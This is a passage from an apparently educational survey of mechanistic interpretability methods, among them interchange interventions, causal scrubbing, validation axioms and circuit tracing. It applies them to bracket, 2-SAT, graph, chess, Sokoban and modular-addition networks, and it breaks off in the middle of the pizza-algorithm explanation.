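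$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{output true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8.$$

The two units hold p and q exactly, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor. Replacing the base's p with the donor's should make the output true. If we copy only h₁ from the donor, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the output stays false, which wrongly suggests that the network has no separate variable for p. If we instead undo the rotation, set the first coordinate to 1 and rotate again, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28. The sum is 1.88 and the output is true, as predicted.

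Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, it rotates the activations at a chosen place, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second pair is equal, then compares them. The search found directions for both variables with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

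It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to say whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differed in a single word. The proposed variable was whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that the directions held the identities of the two words, side by side, and not the relation between them. Moving both words together has the same effect as moving the relation, so the interchange could not tell these apart. In the equality network, the directions could not be split in this way, which is better evidence that the network computes the relation itself. A perfect score from a search therefore calls for a second check on what the directions contain. (A later section covers proofs that unrestricted alignments are too permissive, and how many interventions a test needs.)

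### Causal scrubbing on a bracket-balancing transformer

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, instead replaces activations without changing the variable and checks that the network's behavior stays largely the same. In the three-number network, the larger of a and b is 5 on both the base input (3, 5, 4) and the input (5, 1, 9). The hypothesis therefore predicts that replacing u and v with their values on the second input, 4 and 1, won't change the output, and it does stay at 5. If the hypothesis gives an activation no role, scrubbing replaces it with its value on a random input. It makes all these replacements in a single run, working backwards from the output and choosing new donor inputs at each step, so the run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

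The score depends on how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the right answer scores 100%, because it allows swaps only between inputs with the same answer.

The method's developers tested it on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer is 99.99% accurate on the random strings used in the test. In the algorithm they had already worked out by hand, a balanced string must pass two tests. The count test requires exactly half of the brackets to be open. The depth test requires that the share of open brackets never exceed one half when reading from the right-hand end. For example, "())(" passes the count test but fails the depth test, because its last bracket is open. In the proposed mechanism, a head in the first layer computes the shares, layers of ReLU-like units turn them into passes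 and fails, and three later heads carry the results to the output, two for the count test and one for the depth test.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A: three heads carry the count and depth tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but the count heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
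| C: as B, with the source of the count heads' input | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as B, with a separate depth test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with shares corrected for how the first head really attends | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| C and E together, with the direction that encodes the shares | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled among inputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Hypothesis B improved on A, but A's score of 88% had not shown that a check was missing. A wrong variable can score well if it usually agrees with the right one. The evidence for the first-layer head in hypothesis C is also weaker than its 88% suggests. Replacing that head's output with values from random inputs on the paths in question still gave a score of 84%.

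The recovery percentages are hard to interpret because zero recovery is set at the loss after shuffling the network's outputs. That loss is high because the network is very confident, so shuffling turns many of its outputs into confident mistakes. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a predictor that ignores its input and always gives a 26% chance of "balanced" has a loss of 0.57. This counts as 87% recovery, more than the complete hypothesis achieves. The hypothesis does better on accuracy, preserving 82% compared with the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". It seems to capture a real part of the mechanism but leave out a good deal. One of the developers later wrote that it was unclear whether scores like these meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing.

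Some of the loss probably comes from the test itself. When hypothesis D is tested, the depth head's input at each position comes from a different donor, up to 40 in all. The head outputs "unbalanced" if it detects a failure anywhere, so a small inaccuracy at any one position can spoil the result. The sampling can also inflate a hypothesis's score. Declaring the second attention layer's output irrelevant to the depth test raised hypothesis D's score from 77% to 81%, an improvement the researchers considered unjustified.

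### Four conditions, tested on 2-SAT

Interchange accuracy and causal scrubbing both judge an account by the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a revised version of the 2-SAT paper introduced earlier, argue that one should also compare the intermediate states directly. They use a function α that translates activations into the algorithm's states, much as a probe does, and a function γ that translates the algorithm's states back into activations. Write $t_{\le i}$ for the network's first i steps, $t_{>i}$ for the rest, and $h_i$ and $h_{\le i}$ for the corresponding steps of the algorithm. The four conditions, which they call axioms, are

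$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\\
\text{component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\\
\text{prefix replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))\\
\text{component replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))
\end{aligned}
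$$

The equivalence conditions compare the algorithm's states with the network's. The replaceability conditions put the algorithm's states into the network and compare the network's outputs with and without the replacement. Both types have a prefix version, which runs the algorithm from the start, and a component version, which tests one step on the network's own earlier state. Each condition must hold for all but a small share ε of inputs.

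A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Setting x₁ to true satisfies both of these. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on problems with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of new ones correctly.

The attention patterns suggested that the first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, the head attends mainly to that clause's two entries, so the state at that position can represent the whole clause. The second layer was harder to interpret. Only 34 of its 512 ReLU units have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each unit responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network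 can check them all, and it answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 units is strongly active.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two descriptions of what the units respond to. In the simple description, a unit is active if at least one assignment from some set satisfies the formula. The detailed one uses a decision tree, which can also express exceptions, because certain units become less active when some assignments satisfy the formula. The table gives the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates.

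| Condition | Parsing | Evaluation, detailed | Evaluation, simple | Final "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | under 0.01% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3% (detailed), 0.3% (simple) |
| Component equivalence | under 0.01% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% (detailed), 0.3% (simple) |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The simple description gets the internal states wrong much more often than the detailed one, yet it preserves the output better. It would have scored higher on a test of outputs alone, which is a good reason to compare internal states as well. The explanation is unfinished, because even the detailed description is wrong about at least one of the 34 units on nearly a fifth of formulas. The summary "the network tries assignments and accepts if one works" is well supported, but the account of which unit tries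 which assignments is not yet accurate.

The results depend on what counts as the same state. Parsing matched perfectly when "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as equal, but the error rate was 85% when the order had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable here, since the two clauses mean the same thing. The choice is harder to justify in a second network that Palumbo and colleagues examined, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder. An existing explanation of that network matched perfectly when they counted states with the same effect on later steps as equal. When they instead rounded the values at the network's second step to one decimal place, the explanation never matched. Equating states by their effects ignores harmless variation, but it also makes the comparison more like another test of outputs.

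### Unrealistic activations and backup components

A replacement can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and the network's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. In the 2-SAT study, γ sets every active unit to 2, although any value above 0.5 counts as active. Without this amplification, the substitution changed the output on 25% of formulas for the detailed description and 13% for the simple one. The low replaceability errors in the table therefore depend partly on a stronger signal than the hypothesis requires.

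Testing on natural activations helps to resolve the doubt. The 0.4% error for the final step comes from applying "or" to the network's own unit activations, without amplification, so that step of the account holds under normal conditions. Researchers can also check whether substituted values fall within the range seen on real inputs, and choose donors that differ as little as possible from the base. Even then, individually realistic activations can form an unrealistic combination, as those from the 40 donors in the bracket test may do.

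Backup components cause the opposite problem, in which an intervention has too little effect. Several assignments may satisfy the same 2-SAT formula and activate several units, any one of which is enough for the answer "satisfiable". Removing a single unit then doesn't change the answer. Someone who ablated the 34 units one at a time might conclude that most of them hardly matter, although together they supply all the evidence for "satisfiable". Ablating groups of components reveals this redundancy. Another useful test is to keep only the proposed components and remove everything else.

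### Calibrating a method on known mechanisms

When a test gives a surprising result, either the hypothesis or the method could be wrong. Trying the method on a network whose mechanism is known can help show which. Tracr, the compiler described earlier, produces such networks. Its sorting network works by counting, so a sound method should locate the counts and reject the claim that the network sorts by selection. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

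Researchers can get closer to ordinary networks by training a network to contain a chosen mechanism. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) fixes in advance which activations should stand for which variables, then uses interchange interventions to train the weights until swapping those activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search instead fixes the weights and learns the alignment. The remaining weights could still solve the task in another way, so the transformers in InterpBench (2024) were trained with a penalty when components outside the intended circuit affected the output.

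In some cases theory predicts what ordinary training will produce. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied graph neural networks, which keep a set of activations for each point in a network of connected points and update it from the point's neighbours. They trained one to find shortest distances from a starting point. The textbook method, Bellman-Ford, repeatedly applies

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_u\,(d_u + w_{u,v}),$$

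where $d_u$ is the current distance to a neighbour u and $w_{u,v}$ is the length of the connection. If A is 2 from the start, B is 7 from the start, and A and B are 3 apart, then the first step gives B a distance of 7 and the second lowers it to 2 + 3 = 5.

Earlier theoretical work showed that a two-layer network of this kind, trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, must learn Bellman-Ford, and that the smallest circuit for it has ten weights. The trained network has 18,240 connections between units. Removing each in turn would take 18,240 runs per input, so MINAR estimates the effects from gradients. It scores each connection by multiplying the change in activation between a normal and a corrupted input by the sensitivity of the network's error to that activation. Scoring all the connections takes three passes through the network for each pair of inputs. MINAR then builds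 a circuit from complete paths between input and output that contain the highest-scoring connections.

MINAR recovered exactly the predicted ten weights. On test graphs of up to 200 points, the full network had an error of 0.058, the circuit alone had 0.055, and the network without the circuit had about 21,900. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. But this was an easy test, because ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same circuit. The only scoring method that failed used the gradient with respect to each weight. On a larger, less sparse network trained on seven graph algorithms, ranking by weight size did worst on most tasks, and the gradient method often did best. Results on a simple network are therefore a poor guide to which method will work best on a more complex one.

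He and colleagues also trained a network to do two tasks at once. As well as finding distances, it had to say which points the start can reach, a question that breadth-first search answers by spreading outward one connection at a time. The network got every reachability question in the test set right, so it would be natural to conclude that it had learned breadth-first search. The circuit contained no such procedure. It was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit, with one added step:

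$$\text{reachability score} = 2.65 - 0.29 \times (\text{internal distance}).$$

The network classifies a point as reachable if its internal distance is below about 9. This works because points that the start can't reach keep their initial value of 1,000. The threshold also suggests a way to distinguish the network from breadth-first search, using an input that the test set evidently lacked. If the start can reach a point only over a very long connection, breadth-first search would classify the point as reachable, but the network should wrongly classify it as unreachable.

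No language model's algorithms are completely known, so researchers calibrate methods for language models against mechanisms they have partly worked out. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a newer method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which Hanna and colleagues had traced to a few heads and late layers. The method trains a substitute for the model's ReLU-like layers, made of about 590,000 features with only about 80 active at a time, and then traces which features affect an answer. For a war that began in 1711, it found influential features that favour later years, as expected. But one of the strongest favours 62 even when the war began in 1790, whereas the units that Hanna and colleagues examined adjust to the start year. Goodfire chose its features from the single 1711 prompt, which may explain part of the difference, and a feature may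 look different alone than in combination with others. The original account could also be incomplete. In a compiled network, one could check which explanation is right, but in GPT-2 the disagreement doesn't show whether the new method or the original account is wrong.

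## Deciding whether a game-playing network searches

Game-playing networks are a middle case between compiled networks and language models. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network chooses its moves, but programmers have written search algorithms for games for decades, so researchers know roughly what to look for.

### What would count as search

A network searches if it does four things while choosing a move:

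1. It represents future states of the game, or the moves that lead to them.
2. It generates more than one possible continuation.
3. It evaluates the continuations by where they lead.
4. It chooses its move on the basis of that evaluation.

The textbook algorithm for two-player games is minimax. It follows possible moves to some depth, gives each final position s a rough score h(s), and works backwards:

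$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the search stops at } s\\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the player moves at } s\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves at } s,\end{cases}$$

where s′ runs over the positions one move later. Suppose White can either take a pawn or put a knight where Black must capture it. If h counts material, the position scores +1 just after the pawn capture and 0 just after the knight move. But Black can answer the pawn capture by taking a rook, which makes the score −4, while capturing the knight allows White to give checkmate, which we can score as +100. Minimax therefore chooses the knight move.

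A network could choose the same move by pattern recognition. If similar arrangements of knight, rook and king were common in its training games, it could have learned to score the knight move highly without searching. Strong play is therefore weak evidence of search, especially for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela runs an explicit search outside its neural network, and training pushes its policy network, the part that chooses moves, to predict which moves that search will favour. The policy network alone has reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*), but it could have done so by predicting the search's results without searching itself.

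Researchers disagree about how much of the definition a network must meet. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) judges planning by behaviour, specifically whether a network handles new problems, learns from little data and improves with extra time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) requires a network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reserves the word "search" for generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest value. A network that revises a single plan until it works could meet Bush et al.'s definition but not Taufeeque et al.'s.

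### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move from the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about future moves at the squares those moves involve. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

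"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions where look-ahead is likely to be useful. It starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a winning line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. It keeps a puzzle only if the full network gives each of the winning side's moves at least 50% probability. A much smaller Leela network must give none of those moves more than 10%, since simple patterns might otherwise be enough to solve the puzzle. The small network must also give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line is predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remain.

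The researchers also used the small network to choose altered positions for activation patching. They changed one pawn or piece so that the full network no longer favoured the winning move, and picked the change that affected the small network least. Any effect of patching was then more likely to come from something subtler than the patterns the small network had learned.

Patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

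Attention heads carry this information between squares. One head in layer 12 often attends from the first move's landing square to the third's. Setting that attention share to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 shares together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as rooks. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's landing square, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what the piece would do on its new square.

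Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe with the same form as an attention score:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ holds the activations at square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe predicted the landing square of the optimal move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. This control shows that training made the information easier to read, but the probe could still be doing part of the calculation.

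These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and that this representation affects its choice, but they don't show much of what search requires. Jenner and colleagues followed one winning line per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also don't offer a precise algorithm. The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, although minimax depends on that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter.

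The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. In puzzles where they land on different squares, the effects were weaker, and the single attention share in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

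Look-ahead sometimes extends beyond the third move. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of first move. In seven-move puzzles, a probe predicted the last landing square with low accuracy, but did better than a probe on an untrained network. The layer-12 head responds to similar arrangements of squares at different distances, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses one mechanism along the line of moves. We would expect search to involve such reuse, but a network could also reuse a learned pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

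To look for evidence that the network considers alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. Part of this effect is automatic because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the other more likely. The result supports the claim that future moves in each line contribute to the score of that line's first move, but it doesn't show that those scores measure how good the resulting positions are.

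Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar arrangement in a newer Leela network. They traced which features affected each candidate move, using a substitute for the network's layers like the one in Goodfire's GPT-2 study. Different moves had largely separate, parallel pathways. The output stage's design makes this more likely, because it scores each move from its start and end squares.

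In one of Lin and colleagues' positions, White's queen can give checkmate immediately, so any search that looks one move ahead and recognises checkmate would find it. The network gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this error to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around the pawn on g2. The network therefore doesn't reliably follow even a one-move search, although it might find the mate internally and then give it too little weight.

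### Right answers that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied its output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped there. They call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranks first after some earlier layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

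The right move could appear in an earlier layer without look-ahead, because the earlier layers favour aggressive moves in general, and 77% of right moves in the forgotten puzzles are checks and 78% are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

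The most direct evidence comes from forgotten puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Removing the single attention share in layer 12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. In at least those puzzles, look-ahead helped keep the right move first until the last layer replaced it.

The replacement is usually a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They estimated a direction in the activations that makes the network favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

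On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 more and fail 129 that it had previously solved. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than recover answers the network had already found. It makes play more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but it isn't the share of puzzles that look-ahead had solved.

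The last layer makes the network play much better overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier. On forgotten puzzles, though, the last layer's change is a mistake even by the standard used in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets, and on these puzzles it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

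Look-ahead can therefore find the right move and raise its score while the network plays a different one. Finding an algorithm inside a network, even one with a causal effect, does not show that it determines the output. Researchers also need to measure how often the algorithm's result decides the final choice, including in positions the network gets wrong. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved, so their data could not have revealed this failure.

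Language models can show a similar gap in their written reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They extracted the moves and replies considered in 9,696 pieces of reasoning from 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, and arranged them as search trees. They then tried to predict the models' moves using either minimax over the whole tree or a myopic rule that scores only the positions just after each candidate move. In the knight example, the myopic rule would take the pawn.

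The myopic rule predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. Where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right on 1,236 turns and minimax alone on 512. The researchers chose the scoring formula that both rules used, and it might misjudge deep positions. But deleting selected paragraphs of the reasoning also indicated that the models' choices of move depend mostly on shallow positions, even though the models wrote out deeper lines.

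### From thinking time to a mechanism in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game using only rewards, with no built-in search procedure. Its best-studied version has three layers, each with 32 activations per square, and runs through them three times before every move. The layers update each square from its neighbours using kernels, which are small tables of weights applied in the same way across the grid.

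Early evidence came from giving the network extra time before it moved. Guez and colleagues made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy, which gained 4.7% with six waiting steps. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them had put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

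The network also tends to walk in circles near the start of a level. Adding six waiting steps eliminated about 75% of these circles, which suggests that the circles serve as extra computing time. All this is consistent with search, but a network might also need time just to carry information across the board.

Bush and colleagues used probes to find out what changes during the extra time. One probe used the activations at a single square to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the visible board. The predictions for all the squares together form routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate over five waiting steps. In some examples, the routes grew from the box and the target at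 once, or switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends.

The researchers then changed the network's plans by adding a probe's direction vector to the activations at selected squares, to mark a short route as unused and a longer one as chosen. With edits to the last layer, the player took the longer route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network therefore acts on the information the probes detect, at least in these simple, hand-made levels.

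On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that changing one planned box movement altered the network's action as intended in 49% of cases, while changing a planned player movement did so in 7%. The box probe could still predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. But they found no representation of how good each plan was and no sign that the network held several plans at once. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans without searching.

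Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then read the plan directly from the network's channels. A channel is one of the 32 activations in a layer, taken across every square. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. High activation at a square in a box-right channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right.

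Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still caused a 41.3% drop. Editing the player-movement channels directly redirected the player in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits made with the earlier probes. The probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

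With the channels labelled, the researchers could read from the kernels how the network builds a plan:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels beside them.
2. Plan-extension kernels copy these activations to neighbouring squares, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels turn corners.
3. Obstacles and targets add negative activations, which stop the extension.
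4. If a route is blocked, the extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it and erase it.
5. If routes in different directions leave the same square, their channels suppress one another until the strongest remains.

In an idealised example, a box on square 1 of a corridor must reach a target on square 5. Activations for moving the box right start on squares 1 and 4, then spread to 2 and 3, which completes the route.

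In a level with two equally good routes, both routes were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels linking the two directions, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network, trained only on 10 × 10 grids, solved a 40 × 40 level. The account suggests that a longer route would need stronger extension.

This is the competition between plans that the 2024 study had not found. The evaluation is cruder than in minimax. A strong activation indicates roughly that a route connects a box to a target without hitting an obstacle, but it doesn't reflect the route's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. The network seems to search among routes, though it does not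 search a tree of whole-board positions.

### How much of each network has been explained

| | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 109 million weights | 1.29 million weights |
| Future moves | Up to the seventh move, weakly, in selected puzzles | Box movements about 50 steps ahead |
| Alternatives | Two lines affect the choice in some puzzles | Competing routes are visible in the channels |
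| Evaluation | Unknown | Strength of activation, which ignores route length |
| Effect on the chosen move | Large in many solved puzzles, overridden in forgotten ones | Edits to box channels redirect the player in 86% of cases |
| Mechanism | Some important heads, but no full algorithm | Kernels for starting, extending, pruning and choosing routes |

The Sokoban account is much more complete. It describes weights the network uses on every level, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random starts. They still call their account partial, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Their main tests alter or remove parts of the network rather than run the described algorithm in its place.

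For Leela, the largest gap in the evidence is whether the network evaluates future positions. One could test this by looking for activations that represent how good a future position is, then lowering that value for the position after the opponent's best reply. If the network searches, it should switch to the first move that minimax would choose given the lowered value. The test would have to work in ordinary positions as well as sacrifices, and in puzzles the network gets wrong as well as those it solves.

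## Addition networks and their competing explanations

Networks trained to add are tiny compared with Leela, and many get every sum right. But different groups have studied very similar networks and described different procedures, which has led to one of the longest disputes in mechanistic interpretability.

The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives each number as a token.

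### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add with modulus 113. They concluded that it places each number on a circle, adds the angles and reads off the result. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of both angles, and the attention and ReLU layers combine them:

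$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to a sum over a few frequencies:

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 with modulus 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

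| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The runners-up score 0.62 at every frequency, but they are different candidates each time, so their scores cancel when the columns are added. This matters much more with modulus 113, where frequency 1 alone would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of its neighbours.

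The circle also explains why a periodic code suits addition. A network that stored only the size of 5 + 4 would have to detect that 9 exceeds 6 and subtract 7. On the circle, 9 (at 462.9°) and 2 (at 102.9°) are already the same point. In ordinary addition, a circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit of a sum in the same way.

The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The embedding has sizeable components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers make substantial use of only five of them. The weights from the ReLU units to the logits lie almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto those directions and found that the sine or cosine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them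 raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the mechanism through training. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them all, but it still failed on the rest. From about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), its loss on both sets barely changed. Over the same period, deleting the five frequencies from its logits hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was replacing its memorised answers with the trigonometric mechanism, but an ordinary test of its outputs would have shown almost no change. Accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

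The formulas require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a ReLU unit doesn't multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that the attention and ReLU layers together produce the right products, without showing how the ReLU layer contributes.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this mechanism the clock and attributed the multiplication to attention, which multiplies each token's contribution by a share that depends on the input. They then trained a transformer with fixed attention shares to add modulo 59. It also learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings formed circles too.

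They concluded that this network uses a different procedure, the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. To add two numbers, the network only has to compute which line their midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

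It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle. The direction of 2 is 60° and that of 8 is 240°, and doubling either one gives 120°, the position of 4. Doubling requires no multiplication of one input by the other, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting logits differ from the clock's by one factor:

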